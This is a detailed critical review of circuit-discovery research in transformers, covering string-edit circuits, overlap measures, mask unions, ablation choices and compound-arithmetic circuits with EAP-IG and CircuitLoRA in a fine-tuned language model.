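No value is clearly the right one. Raising faithfulness on repeat from 0.951 to 0.994 more than triples the circuit's size, and the extra units might be rarely needed parts of the mechanism or might only fit small details of the network's probabilities.

Unlike the method of Csordás and colleagues, the search does not sample masks at random. Savarese and colleagues argue that sampling makes training noisy and creates a gap between the masks used in training and the fixed mask used afterwards. When Mondorf and colleagues searched for the prepend circuit five times with different random seeds, they got exactly the same circuit each time. This rules out the random seed as a source of error, but all five searches started with the same dial settings. If the network has two redundant routes for prepending,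 the searches could all have settled on the same one.

### A check on networks with known circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained network, so Mondorf and colleagues first tried their method on networks whose circuits they knew. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. Mondorf and colleagues wrote programs for copy, echo, reverse and swap, and compiled each into a separate small network. The copy network has one layer and the swap network has six.

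The search recovered every unit of the known circuits for copy, reverse and swap, with 100% faithfulness. The compiled echo program gave the right answer only 42% of the time, and its circuit reproduced that behaviour, including the errors, with 100% faithfulness.

The check shows that the search can find the right units when a network contains one clean circuit. But each compiled network does only one operation, and there is no reason to expect backup routes in it. The check therefore can't show whether the method separates operations that share units, which is the difficulty in the trained network. Lindner and colleagues list limited realism among the drawbacks of compiled models. All the results that follow come from the trained network.

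### Ten faithful circuits

To compare faithfulness across tasks, the team needed a score with fixed limits. Let *p* be the circuit's probabilities for the next symbol, *q* the full network's, and *m* the average of the two. Faithfulness is

1 − [KL(*p*‖*m*) + KL(*q*‖*m*)] / (2 log 2),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Identical predictions score 1. If the circuit is certain of one symbol and the network is certain of another, the score is 0. Accuracy is stricter, since it counts an answer only if the whole string is correct.

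| Operation | Full network's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Circuit's faithfulness | Units kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | 100% | 99% | 0.94 | 13% |
| echo | 100% | 93% | 0.96 | 15% |
| swap | 100% | 94% | 0.95 | 16% |
| shift | 99% | 95% | 0.95 | 16% |
| reverse | 99% | 96% | 0.96 | 16% |
| repeat | 94% | 86% | 0.95 | 20% |
| remove_second | 100% | 92% | 0.92 | 16% |
| remove_first | 98% | 97% | 0.99 | 28% |
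| append | 85% | 75% | 0.90 | 34% |
| prepend | 83% | 73% | 0.93 | 39% |

Every circuit does its own task nearly as well as the full network, with the largest losses on append and prepend. The copy circuit is the smallest and the prepend circuit the largest. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that more complex operations use more of the network. For instance, remove_second may only require copying up to the comma, whereas remove_first requires finding where the second string begins.

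However, the team set λ to 0.0001 for the one-string operations and 0.00001 for the two-string ones. The smaller penalty leaves more units in the circuit, so it explains some of the difference in size. At 0.00001, the repeat circuit would contain 32% of the units, more than the remove_first circuit. The copy circuit would contain 16%, the same as the remove_second circuit, which fits the idea that remove_second is little more than copying.

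The units are also spread unevenly through the network. The copy circuit keeps an average of 24% of the units in the decoder's cross-attention blocks but only 4% in its other blocks. That makes sense for copying, which mostly moves symbols from the input to the output.

### Running a circuit on another task

If echo and repeat contain copying as a step, their circuits might be able to copy. Mondorf and colleagues tested this by running each circuit on the other operations' tasks. The repeat circuit got 90% of the copy examples right, the echo circuit 83% and the swap circuit 65%. The copy circuit got 0% of the echo and repeat examples right and 16% of the swap examples.

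The faithfulness scores look less one-sided. On swap examples, the copy circuit scores 0.64, averaged over every token, or symbol, in the answer. But swapping A B C D E gives E B C D A, which leaves three of the five symbols in place, so a circuit that ignored the instruction and copied the string would get about 60% of the symbols right.

When the team counted only the tokens on which the two operations disagree, the copy circuit's faithfulness fell from 0.64 to 0.01, so it does essentially no swapping. String edits leave many symbols in place, so averaging over all tokens can make two operations appear to share a mechanism when only their outputs are similar. The same risk exists whenever two tasks share long stretches of output.

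The nested examples probably explain the apparent conflict between the 16% accuracy and that 0.01. Swapping a string twice restores it, so copying gives the right answer to "swap swap A B C". The copy circuit also gets 10% of reverse examples right, where reversing twice restores the string, but only 1% of shift examples, where shifting twice usually doesn't.

Copying and repeating produce the same output until the end of the string, where copying stops and repeating starts the string again. At that point, the repeat circuit's faithfulness to the full network on copy examples is 1.00, so it stops when the instruction is to copy. Although the search used only repeat examples, the circuit contains enough of the network to tell "copy" from "repeat".

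Among the circuits for two-string operations, the prepend circuit does best on other tasks. It gets 88% of remove_second examples right, 64% of append examples and 41% of remove_first examples. Its size may help, since it keeps 39% of all units, but the append circuit keeps 34% and gets at most 3% on any of the other three tasks. The remove_first circuit gets 55% on remove_second, while the remove_second circuit gets 0% on every task but its own.

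### Overlap does not track ability

Mondorf and colleagues measured how many units the circuits share, using intersection over union (IoU). Most pairs of circuits have an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlap more, with IoUs from 0.36 to 0.42, and those for append and prepend have an IoU of 0.46. They conclude that circuits with similar functions share more units.

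They don't compare these figures with chance, though the circuit sizes make that easy. By the formula given earlier, two unrelated circuits that each hold 39% of the units would have an IoU of about 0.24, and two that each hold 20% would have about 0.11. An IoU of 0.25 would be about the chance level for two circuits as large as prepend, but more than double it for two as large as repeat. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) includes such a check for 200 circuits in GPT-2 Large, each found for a different question-answering example. Across all 19,900 pairs, the circuits overlapped substantially more than random sets of the same sizes.

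| Pair | IoU | IoU expected by chance | First circuit on second task | Second circuit on first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| append, prepend | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0% | 64% |
| reverse, swap | 0.42 | 0.09 | 1% | 27% |
| echo, copy | 0.39 | 0.07 | 83% | 0% |
| swap, shift | 0.38 | 0.09 | 7% | 0% |
| reverse, shift | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |
| repeat, copy | 0.27 | 0.09 | 90% | 0% |

These chance figures are somewhat too low because the circuits favour the same blocks. A stricter baseline can be calculated from the published figures for each block by keeping each circuit's actual share of the block but choosing the units within it at random. This raises the expected IoU to about 0.15 for reverse and swap and about 0.29 for append and prepend, still well below the observed values. But for copy and append, the observed 0.18 is only slightly above the stricter baseline of 0.14.

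The high overlaps are real, but they don't predict which circuits can do each other's tasks. Reverse, swap and shift share the most units among the one-string operations, but their circuits do poorly on each other's tasks. The swap circuit does best, scoring 27% on reverse, and part of that may come from short strings, since swapping and reversing give the same answer for strings of two or three symbols. Repeat and copy share fewer units than any pair in the trio, yet the repeat circuit copies almost perfectly.

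The three operations may share units for a common part of the job, such as keeping track of positions, but use different units to determine the new order. The overlap would then reflect real reuse of a component too small to do any of the tasks alone. Testing this would require ablating only the shared units and checking whether all three operations fail. IoU also has a more basic limitation as a guide to transfer, because it has no direction. The prepend circuit can append but the append circuit can't prepend, and IoU gives only one value for the pair.

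### Is the copy circuit inside the others?

Mondorf and colleagues use a second measure, *intersection over minimum* (IoM), to check whether a larger circuit contains a smaller one. IoM is the number of units the two circuits share divided by the size of the smaller circuit, so a value of 1 means that the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. They conclude from these values that the copy circuit is "largely embedded within the other circuits".

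That reading is generous, because the other nine circuits each contain only 42% to 57% of the copy circuit. This overlap is more than chance, since a circuit with 16% of the network's units would contain about 16% of the copy circuit if the two were unrelated, or 27% under the stricter baseline for reverse. But it is far less than we would expect if repeating meant running the copy circuit twice.

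The circuits' overlap with the copy circuit is further evidence against that picture. The repeat circuit copies best but contains the smallest share of the copy circuit, 42%, while the reverse circuit contains the largest share, 57%, and can't copy at all. The IoU values and circuit sizes imply a smaller gap, roughly 53% for repeat and 56% for reverse, but repeat still has no advantage. An unusually large share of the copy circuit therefore doesn't explain why the repeat circuit can copy.

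The repeat circuit's success shows that the network can copy without many of the units in the copy circuit. The simplest explanation is that the network has several routes for moving symbols to the output, and the two searches kept different ones. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee complete circuits, so low containment can't rule out reuse. The repeat circuit might use the same mechanism the full network uses to copy, while the copy circuit contains only one of that mechanism's interchangeable parts.

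The copy circuit's failure to repeat is also weak evidence against reuse. To write a string twice, a network needs units that make it start again where it would otherwise stop. Copying doesn't require those units, so a search on copy examples could drop them. Repeating could still consist of copying plus a connecting part, since a copy circuit without that part would score 0%, as this one did.

The published comparisons run whole circuits and count shared units, so they don't show what the shared units do. An experimenter could use the same masks to test this more directly. One test would keep only the units shared by the copy and repeat circuits and check whether those units alone can perform copy. Removing them from the full network would then show whether both operations depend on them.

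### A different ablation gives different circuits

The team repeated the whole search with zero ablation. The circuits were smaller but ranked similarly by size, from 8% of the units for copy to 37% for prepend. They overlapped with one another in much the same pattern.

For a single operation, though, the two methods often produced circuits with different units. The zero-ablated and mean-ablated circuits for copy have an IoU of 0.19, which is above the 0.05 expected by chance but below the 0.34 between the mean-ablated circuits for copy and reverse. The same is true of the other one-string operations except repeat, with IoUs of 0.21 to 0.24 between the two versions. For these operations, changing the replacement value altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The larger circuits were more stable, with the IoU between versions reaching 0.54 for prepend.

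The pattern of transfer changed as well. With zero ablation, the echo, repeat and swap circuits each got only 1% of the copy examples right, compared with 83%, 90% and 65% before. Some of this is because the repeat and swap circuits were poor, getting only about a quarter of their own examples right with zero ablation. But the echo circuit still got 76% of its own examples right.

On copy examples, the zero-ablated repeat circuit had a faithfulness of 0.74 over all tokens, but only 0.08 on the tokens where copying and repeating differ. This suggests that it mostly wrote the right symbols and then failed to stop. The evidence that bigger circuits can copy is therefore stronger for moving symbols across in order than for stopping in the right place.

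Mean ablation may be one reason why the copy circuit ignores the instruction to swap. A unit's average over copy examples still carries whatever is common to all of them, including the fact that the instruction is "copy". Mondorf and colleagues keep these averages when they run the copy circuit on a swap example, so thousands of ablated units go on supplying values typical of copying. This can't be the only reason, because the zero-ablated copy circuit doesn't receive those values and still scores just 0.03 on the tokens where the two tasks differ. The team concludes more generally that a circuit's behaviour depends on what it excludes as well as on what it includes.

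### Nested operations

All ten circuits are for single operations. Mondorf and colleagues also trained their network on compound operations, such as echoing and then reversing, but they didn't search for circuits for these, so they didn't measure coverage.

The behaviour of similar networks gives some idea of what a search might find. Hupkes and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained on PCFG SET processes a nested instruction step by step. They had the network do the innermost operation, put its answer back into the instruction, and repeat until only a string was left. A network that already works in steps should give the same result this way as when it answers the whole instruction at once. The two results matched in only 54% of cases.

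Most mismatches involved intermediate strings longer than five symbols, the maximum in training. A network might answer "reverse echo A B C D E" correctly but fail on "reverse A B C D E E", which has the same answer. Hupkes and colleagues infer that the network doesn't apply echo and then reverse. They suggest that it has learned representations for combinations of operations and applies these to the string all at once, which would be a direct solution in the terms used here.

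The inference isn't conclusive, because the failure occurs on a six-symbol string given as input, which the encoder has never had to read. A network that builds the echoed string internally might store it in a form that avoids this problem, then reverse it in a second step.

Another of their experiments suggests that the transformer learned the operations separately. They removed four pairs of directly nested operations from the training data, such as swap applied to the result of repeat, then tested the transformer on inputs containing those pairs. It got 72% right overall and 53% for swap with repeat. That is well below the 92% it reached with ordinary training, but a network that had only memorised a solution for each pair should have failed on nearly all of these inputs. The transformer must be able to recombine some of what it has learned, at least some of the time.

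Behaviour alone can't show whether the recombined pieces are circuits like the ten above. Mondorf and colleagues investigated more directly by merging pairs of their circuits to see what the combinations could do.

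## What happens when two string-edit circuits are merged

Mondorf and colleagues merge two circuits by taking the union of their masks. The order of the circuits doesn't matter with zero ablation, but it does with mean ablation, because each task has its own averages and the team sets every unit outside the union to its average for the first-named circuit's task.

Merging repeat with reverse isn't the same as merging reverse with repeat, even though both unions keep the same units, because the remaining units are fixed at values typical of repeating in one case and of reversing in the other. Going by the published circuit sizes and overlap, the union holds about 28% of the network's 15,360 units, which leaves about 11,000 fixed.

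### Five unions

The team reports results for five unions, each in only one order, on the six one-string operations. The table gives the percentage of answers that were entirely correct.

| Union | Gains on other tasks | First circuit's own task | Second circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeat + reverse | echo: 6% and 0% alone, 78% merged | repeat: 86% → 69% | reverse: 96% → 10% |
| swap + reverse | shift: 7% and 0% alone, 33% merged | swap: 94% → 60% | reverse: 96% → 45% |
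| swap + repeat | reverse: 27% and 12% alone, 56% merged; shift: 7% and 1% alone, 31% merged | swap: 94% → 84% | repeat: 86% → 0% |
| shift + echo | copy: 16% and 83% alone, 94% merged | shift: 95% → 56% | echo: 93% → 46% |
| reverse + echo | swap: 1% and 8% alone, 27% merged; shift: 0% and 0% alone, 15% merged | reverse: 96% → 80% | echo: 93% → 6% |

For reverse + echo on swap, the paper's text gives 31% but its figure gives 27%, which is the number used here.

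Mondorf and colleagues emphasise the gains from merging. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can perform the echo task, yet their union gets 78% of echo examples right. They conclude that merged circuits can have abilities the original circuits lack, which they say suggests some modularity in the network.

They also point out that a merged circuit can gain new abilities but get worse at old ones. On tasks that one member can already do, they describe the union's accuracy as generally a blend of the two members' accuracies. On copy, for instance, the repeat circuit scores 90%, the reverse circuit 0% and their union 80%. But the same union scores 10% on reverse, below both the repeat circuit's 12% and the reverse circuit's 96%. And on repeat, the union of the swap and repeat circuits scores no better than the swap circuit, which can't repeat at all.

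### A union of masks is not a composition of functions

The union of the repeat and reverse circuits scored 78% on echo, a third primitive task. Echoing the string A B C gives A B C C, while reversing it and then repeating the result gives C B A C B A. The 78% therefore doesn't show whether the union can reverse a string and then repeat it, so it isn't evidence that the network builds compound tasks from circuits for their parts.

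The same is true of the other unions. Swapping the first and last letters of A B C D and then reversing the result gives A C B D, but the union of the swap and reverse circuits improved on shift, which gives B C D A.

Merging two circuits takes the union of their masks, which is different from composing their functions. Merging a circuit with itself changes nothing, but applying an operation to its own output usually changes the result. For example, applying the repeat operation to A B gives A B A B, and applying it again gives A B A B A B A B. The union specifies which units are active, but not that one operation should receive the other's output.

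To find out whether the union of the repeat and reverse circuits is the circuit for the compound task, an experimenter would have to run it on mixed instructions such as "repeat reverse A B C", which the full network learned to follow. The team tested the unions only on single-operation data, and they had no separately found circuit for a mixed compound to compare the union with. The string-edit experiments therefore include neither the coverage test nor the sufficiency test.

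Repeat and reverse would be a good pair to start with, because their order doesn't matter. Repeating A B C gives A B C A B C, and reversing that gives C B A C B A, which is also the result of reversing first and then repeating. Swap and reverse can also go in either order. For these pairs, the objection that a union can't record which operation comes first doesn't apply. The depth problem remains, because one operation still has to work on the other's output unless the network can compute the combined result directly.

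The primitive circuits might also contain some of the connecting parts. The search for the reverse circuit used examples such as "reverse reverse A B C", so it would tend to keep any units that handle nesting. If the network uses the same units for nested instructions of every kind, the union will include them. Testing the pure-union account on the existing circuits is therefore fairly favorable to it, and a failure on "repeat reverse A B C" would be stronger evidence against it than a failure on a pair whose order matters.

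### Why a merged circuit might gain a task

Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the gains occur because the union shifts the first circuit's activations towards those of the second. The shifted activations may then happen to suit another task that the full network can do, such as echo. This is possible, but it doesn't predict which task will benefit. For example, it doesn't explain why a shift from repeating towards reversing would improve echo rather than swap.

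A simpler explanation is that the union is a larger piece of a network that already does all ten operations. The full network echoes almost perfectly, while the repeat circuit alone gets 6%. Accuracy on echo has to rise somewhere between 20% and 100% of the units, and adding the reverse circuit's units may restore enough of the network to raise it. On this account, the added units help because they are part of the full network, and it doesn't matter that they came from the reverse circuit.

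The KL divergences between the circuits' predictions and the full network's give this explanation some support. On echo examples, the repeat circuit's divergence is 0.71, while those of the copy, reverse, swap and shift circuits range from 1.63 to 5.64, so the repeat circuit was already the closest to echoing before the merger. For each of the five largest gains in the table, one member of the union was closer to the full network on the new task than any other one-string circuit except the new task's own. Merging therefore seems mostly to have improved circuits that could already nearly do the new task.

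The union was missing only a small part of what echo requires. The repeat circuit can already copy a string. To echo, the union also has to write the last symbol again at the point where the repeat circuit would otherwise stop or start the string over.

Some of the other gains may be smaller than they look, because different operations can give the same answer. Swapping and reversing give the same output on short strings and on doubly nested instructions, so a circuit that always swapped would get many reverse examples right. The swap + repeat union still swaps well, so part of its 56% on reverse could come from swapping. Scoring the unions separately on the tokens where the two tasks' outputs differ would show whether it does. Mondorf and colleagues did this for single circuits but report only accuracy for the unions. The echo result doesn't have this problem, because echoing gives a different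 answer from copying, reversing or repeating on every string longer than one symbol.

The share of the new task's circuit that the union contains doesn't explain the pattern either. The repeat and reverse circuits each contain about half of the echo circuit. The reverse circuit alone contains about 60% of the swap circuit, so the union contains at least that much. Yet the union gets 78% on echo and only 4% on swap.

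### The missing control

A random control would show whether the reverse circuit contributes anything beyond its size. In place of the roughly 1,300 units that the reverse circuit adds to the repeat circuit, the experimenter would add the same number of randomly chosen units, matching the count in each block of the network. The remaining units would stay at their averages for repeat, as in the original union. Repeating this with many random draws would give a range of scores on echo.

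If the random additions also reached about 78%, the size of the mask would explain the gain. If they stayed near 6%, the gain would depend on which units were added. A second control should then add the same number of units from the shift or swap circuit, because any circuit's units may be more useful than random ones. Sheng and Fu used both kinds of control for their nested proofs, testing unions of the wrong single-rule circuits and random units matched for size and layer.

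The published results already show that a union's size alone doesn't determine its score on echo. The swap + repeat union, at 28% of the network, is about as large as repeat + reverse and also contains the entire repeat circuit, but it gets only 13% on echo. The comparison isn't clean, though, because one union uses the averages for swap and the other those for repeat.

### Why merging damages what the circuits could do

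The losses are harder to explain by size. Swap + repeat contains every unit of the repeat circuit but gets 0% on repeat. Reverse + echo contains the entire echo circuit but gets 6% on echo, while repeat + reverse, which was not built from the echo circuit, gets 78% on echo. If a union does better because it restores more of the network, it should do at least as well as its member circuits on their own tasks.

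When a circuit joins a union, units from the other circuit become active. If the circuit is named second, the units outside the union also switch to another task's averages. The table partly separates the effects of these two changes.

A merged circuit uses the same averages as the circuit named first. When the swap circuit is merged with the reverse circuit (swap + reverse), all the swap circuit's units remain active, and the units outside the union keep their previous values. The only difference is that about 1,000 units from the reverse circuit now carry their real activations instead of their averages for swap. That alone reduces accuracy on swap from 94% to 60%. In shift + echo, accuracy on shift falls from 95% to 56% for the same reason. Giving units back their activations from the full network can therefore reduce accuracy.

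This makes sense because the team trained each mask with the excluded units held at their average values. Suppose one unit pushes the network towards a wrong symbol and another cancels that push. Both are active in the full network, so they do no harm there, but a mask search can leave both out. If a merger then restores only the first, nothing cancels its push, and the answer may change. Accuracy can therefore fall at first as units return, and recover only when more of the network is back.

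The averages probably matter too. In all five unions, the circuit named first keeps more of its original accuracy (59% to 89%) than the circuit named second (0% to 49%). The reverse circuit scores 80% on its own task when named first, and 45% and 10% in the two unions where it is named second. Its partner is different each time, and five unions built from the same few circuits aren't much evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if the averages carry information about the task. When the union of repeat and reverse has to reverse a string, the units outside the union supply values typical of repeating.

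Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, make a general version of this argument. They hold that replacing a component's activations with averages, or with values from another input, leaves some information in the network, and that only setting them to zero removes it all. In their tests, circuits that other researchers had found by replacing activations performed close to chance when everything outside the circuit was set to zero. They reject the usual objection that zeros push a network too far from its normal state, and argue that noisy results with zeros reflect poor circuits, not a flaw in the ablation.

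Running the five unions again in the opposite order would directly test whether the averages caused the repeat circuit's collapse. The active units would stay the same and only the averages would change, and no new search would be needed. The averages would be the cause if the repeat circuit recovered when named before swap, and the swap circuit's active units would be the cause if it stayed at 0%. Zero ablation would remove the asymmetry, but it doesn't suit every pair, because the zero-ablated repeat and swap circuits do badly even on their own tasks. The echo, reverse and shift circuits still get 71% to 86% right with zeros, so the unions of echo with reverse and with shift could be tested this way.

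### Unions in other networks

Later experiments suggest that the averages are only part of the problem. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *CircuitTree*, merged circuits from HuBERT, a network trained on recorded speech. Each circuit detects one vowel or consonant. The pruning method that produced the circuits removes weights outright, so no averages can favour one circuit over the other. For pairs of vowels, the plain union still did substantially worse than the two circuits run separately.

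They give two reasons. One is interference, in which a weight that one circuit needs harms the other. The other is that the circuits differ in density, with some keeping 2% to 3% of their weights and others 15% to 20%, so the union behaves like the denser one. The second reason doesn't fit the string edits well, because the repeat circuit is larger than the swap circuit (20% of the units against 16%) but is the one that stops working when the two merge.

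Plain unions can work. Wei and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yu's team in which the union of two GPT-2 circuits, found for different tasks, largely preserved performance on both. So two circuits can coexist in one mask, but neither this experiment nor the string-edit unions show whether they can work on each other's results.

Sheng and Fu took up the idea from Mondorf and colleagues and made the comparison that is missing for string edits. They also examined whether the share of a compound circuit outside the union is related to how well a network learns compound proofs.

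They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train networks further on nested proofs in six conditions. In the two conditions where networks started from a full curriculum, accuracy on nested proofs rose by 25 and 31 percentage points, and 34% and 16% of the compound circuit lay outside the single-rule circuits. In the other four conditions, where networks had started from only single-rule proofs or only nested proofs, that share was at most about 5% and accuracy remained low.

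This fits the idea that learning compound tasks well means learning connecting parts. But the larger gain in accuracy went with the smaller share of units outside the union. The curriculum networks also had the smallest circuits, which would put a larger share of their units outside the union by chance alone. Sheng and Fu treat the link as a pattern across conditions, not as a measured effect.

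## Two-step arithmetic in a fine-tuned language model

The string-edit experiments had no compound circuit to compare the unions with. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied the Mary-and-John sentences, made that comparison for arithmetic in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. Most of their paper is about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. But they also searched for a circuit for addition and subtraction, another for multiplication and division, and a third for problems that need both. They counted how many connections the union of the first two shares with the third, and concluded that the union represents the compound circuit well.

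### Subtract, then multiply

One of the compound problems is (61 − 45) × 45. The first step gives 16, and the second gives 16 × 45 = 720. The model is prompted to give only the final answer, so it can't write down the 16 and read it back. Every compound problem has an addition or subtraction followed by a multiplication or division. This fixed order favours the pure-union account, because one copy of each operation is enough.

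The network could also get the answer without computing 16, by working out 61 × 45 = 2,745 and 45 × 45 = 2,025 and subtracting to get 720. This direct solution uses the same two operations in the opposite order, so its circuit might share many connections with the primitive circuits. A high overlap therefore wouldn't show that the network computes the bracket first.

### Scoring the connections

The team found its circuits with EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. The clean input is an ordinary problem, and the corrupted input is a slightly altered version with a different answer. For the primitive tasks, the team altered the operation, as in changing 12 + 7 to 12 − 7. EAP-IG estimates how much a connection's corrupted activation would change the output:

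score = | (*e*_corr − *e*_clean) · (1/*m*) Σ ∇*L*(*e*ₖ) |.

Here *e*_clean and *e*_corr are the connection's activations in the two runs, and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss. The sum is over *m* points between the two runs, and the team used five.

Suppose a connection carries a single number that differs by 2 between the runs, and the gradients at the five points are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Their average is 0.3, so the score is 0.6. Plain attribution would miss this connection if the gradient at the clean input were 0. Hanna and colleagues point out that it misses every connection when the loss is the KL divergence from the model's normal output. On the clean input the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero.

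EAP-IG has its own weakness, because it gives all the points on the path equal weight. Suppose an activation rises by 9 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 0, and by 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 2. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 10 by the average gradient of 1 and gets 10. Multiplying each rise by its own gradient gives 9 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose this second calculation in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. In their tests, the circuits it found were at least as stable across new data samples as those from EAP-IG.

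Wang and colleagues scored every connection and kept the top 5%. Hanna and colleagues had aimed for 1% to 2%, but with easier tasks and a smaller model. At 5%, the circuits for single tasks were more than 70% faithful. The paper gives no faithfulness figure for the compound circuit.

### Which model, and at what stage

The paper mainly uses Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with 1.4 billion weights. The part on compound tasks doesn't name a model, but the reported shares of weights trained in each fine-tuning run match Pythia-1.4B exactly.

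The paper also doesn't say whether the compared circuits come from before or after fine-tuning. This matters a great deal because the original model hardly ever carries out both steps of a compound problem correctly. Before fine-tuning, it solves 47% of additions and subtractions with numbers up to 100, and 40% of multiplications and divisions. If it could pass the result of one step to the next, and its errors in the two steps were independent, it would solve about 19% of the compound problems, but it solves only 0.9%.

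If the circuits come from this model, the compound circuit mostly describes how the model gets wrong answers. A high faithfulness score wouldn't reveal this, because it measures agreement with the model, not with the correct answers. Before fine-tuning, the team's circuit for additions and subtractions was 78% faithful to a model that got most of them wrong.

The circuits may instead come from three copies of the model, each fine-tuned on its own task. This seems plausible because the method for choosing layers, described below, uses circuits from both before and after fine-tuning. But the copies would have different weights, so a shared connection would be one that matters in several networks, not one that a single network uses for several tasks. The cleanest comparison would take all three circuits from a single network that can do all three tasks.

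### 69 of the top 100 connections

To compare two circuits, the team ranked the connections in each by score and counted how many the circuits shared in their top 100, top 500 and top 1,000. As controls, they compared the addition/subtraction circuit with the multiplication/division circuit and with a circuit for continuing number sequences such as 26, 66, 106, 146.

| Circuits compared | Shared in top 100 | Shared in top 500 | Shared in top 1,000 |
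|---|---|---|---|
| Union and compound | 69 (69%) | 259 (52%) | 470 (47%) |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 (51%) | 187 (37%) | 357 (36%) |
| Addition/subtraction and sequences | 42 (42%) | 156 (31%) | 286 (29%) |

All of these figures are far above uniform chance. Pythia-1.4B has about 231,000 connections, counted the way Hanna and colleagues count them in GPT-2 small, so two random lists of 1,000 connections would share about four. Any two arithmetic circuits easily exceed that baseline, so the union's lead over the first control is more useful. That lead is 18 percentage points in the top 100, 14 in the top 500 and 11 in the top 1,000.

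The overlap falls as the lists get longer, although chance alone would make it rise. One reason may be that the strongest connections handle steps that every arithmetic problem requires, such as reading the numbers and writing the answer, while weaker ones are more specific to a task. The controls decline too, which fits this explanation. Another possible reason is that many lower-ranked connections have similar scores, which would make their order partly noise. A circuit with 5% of the connections has about 11,600 of them, and even the longest list includes less than a tenth of each circuit, so these counts don't measure coverage of the whole compound circuit.

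Even if the union were exactly right, the overlap could fall short of 100%, because two searches for the same circuit don't agree perfectly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated searches for the same task in the same model on resampled data. The average IoU was 0.56, which means that two lists of equal length would share 72% of their connections. With freshly generated data it was 0.79, or 88%. They used other models and language tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it makes 69% look fairly close to the highest overlap one could expect. Wang and colleagues could have measured that limit directly by searching for the compound circuit twice on different problems. They ran stability checks of this kind for the single tasks but report none for the compound one.

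### A control for the union

The controls compare single circuits with each other, so they don't show how much the compound circuit would share with a union of circuits for the wrong tasks. The team could have tested this with any two of the circuits they already had for sequences, least common multiples and linear functions. If such a union also shared about 69 of the top 100 connections, the result would reflect what arithmetic circuits have in common. This is a real possibility, because the wrong single-rule circuits in Sheng and Fu's experiment did most of what the right ones did.

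A union may also have a built-in advantage over a single circuit. Each connection in the union has two scores, one from each primitive task, and the paper doesn't explain how it uses them to rank the connections. If it adds the scores, connections that matter for both tasks rank highest, and those are also the most likely to matter for a third. The multiplication/division circuit alone might account for nearly all of the overlap. Comparing each primitive circuit separately with the compound circuit would test this.

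### What the search could not see

The paper's two examples of input pairs for compound problems give a reason to suspect this, because only the number outside the brackets changes. In one, the clean input is (43 − 7) × 21 and the corrupted input is (43 − 7) × 88. In the other, (82 − 43) / 13 becomes (82 − 43) / 3.

In a language model like Pythia, the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so everything the model computes about 43 − 7 at positions before the last number is identical in the two runs. For those activations, *e*_corr − *e*_clean is zero, and they add nothing to any connection's score. An attention head that later passes the 36 to the multiplication also scores zero if its output is the same in both runs.

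If all the pairs follow this pattern, the search for the compound circuit would mostly miss the subtraction and find mainly the connections that multiply or divide a given number by the last one. The overlap with the union would then provide little evidence about whether the model reuses its subtraction circuit, which is half of what the comparison was meant to test.

The same problem would affect a sufficiency test, which would run the union circuit alone on compound problems. The team never ran one, so it is unknown whether the circuit can solve them. In the usual procedure, every connection outside the circuit gets its activation from the corrupted run. With these pairs, the corrupted run also contains 43 − 7, so the ablated connections would still supply the 36, and a circuit that could only multiply might pass. A fair test would need corrupted inputs that change the bracket too.

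The original example would also work well for testing the intermediate result. If certain activations hold the 16 in (61 − 45) × 45, replacing them with those from (64 − 45) × 45 should change the answer from 720 to 855, while replacing them with those from (46 − 30) × 45 should leave it at 720. If the model instead multiplies out the bracket, it never computes 16, so there would be no such activations to replace.

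### Using the union to guide fine-tuning

The team's second piece of evidence is practical and involves LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a model with less compute and memory than training all its weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their width, the *rank*, limits how much the correction can change.

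Wang and colleagues designed CircuitLoRA to give a higher rank to the layers that need it most. The method compares a task's circuit before and after fine-tuning and adds up the changes in each layer. The five layers with the most change get rank 32, and the other 19 get rank 8. For the compound task, the team chose the five layers in three ways: from the compound circuit, from the union circuit, and at random.

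| Fine-tuning method | Share of weights trained | Accuracy on compound problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.9% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.44% | 60.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 61.1% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 64.7% |
| Five random layers at rank 32 | 0.72% | 62.3% |
| Five layers from the union circuit | 0.72% | 65.5% |
| Five layers from the compound circuit | 0.72% | 67.2% |

The union's layers beat random ones by 3.2 points, about two thirds of the 4.9-point gain from the compound circuit's layers. Using the union could save a round of fine-tuning for someone who already has the circuits for the parts. Getting the compound circuit's "after" version requires fine-tuning the model on the compound task once before fine-tuning it again with the chosen ranks.

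The differences are small, though, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs. Random layers did better than ordinary LoRA at rank 16 with fewer trained weights, so a gap of about a point needn't mean that a method has found anything useful about the model. The union's 0.8-point lead over LoRA at rank 32 is therefore hard to interpret, except as evidence that the union can get a similar score with fewer trained weights. Learning rates may also have contributed, because in the single-task experiments the team usually trained the five chosen layers at a different rate from the rest.

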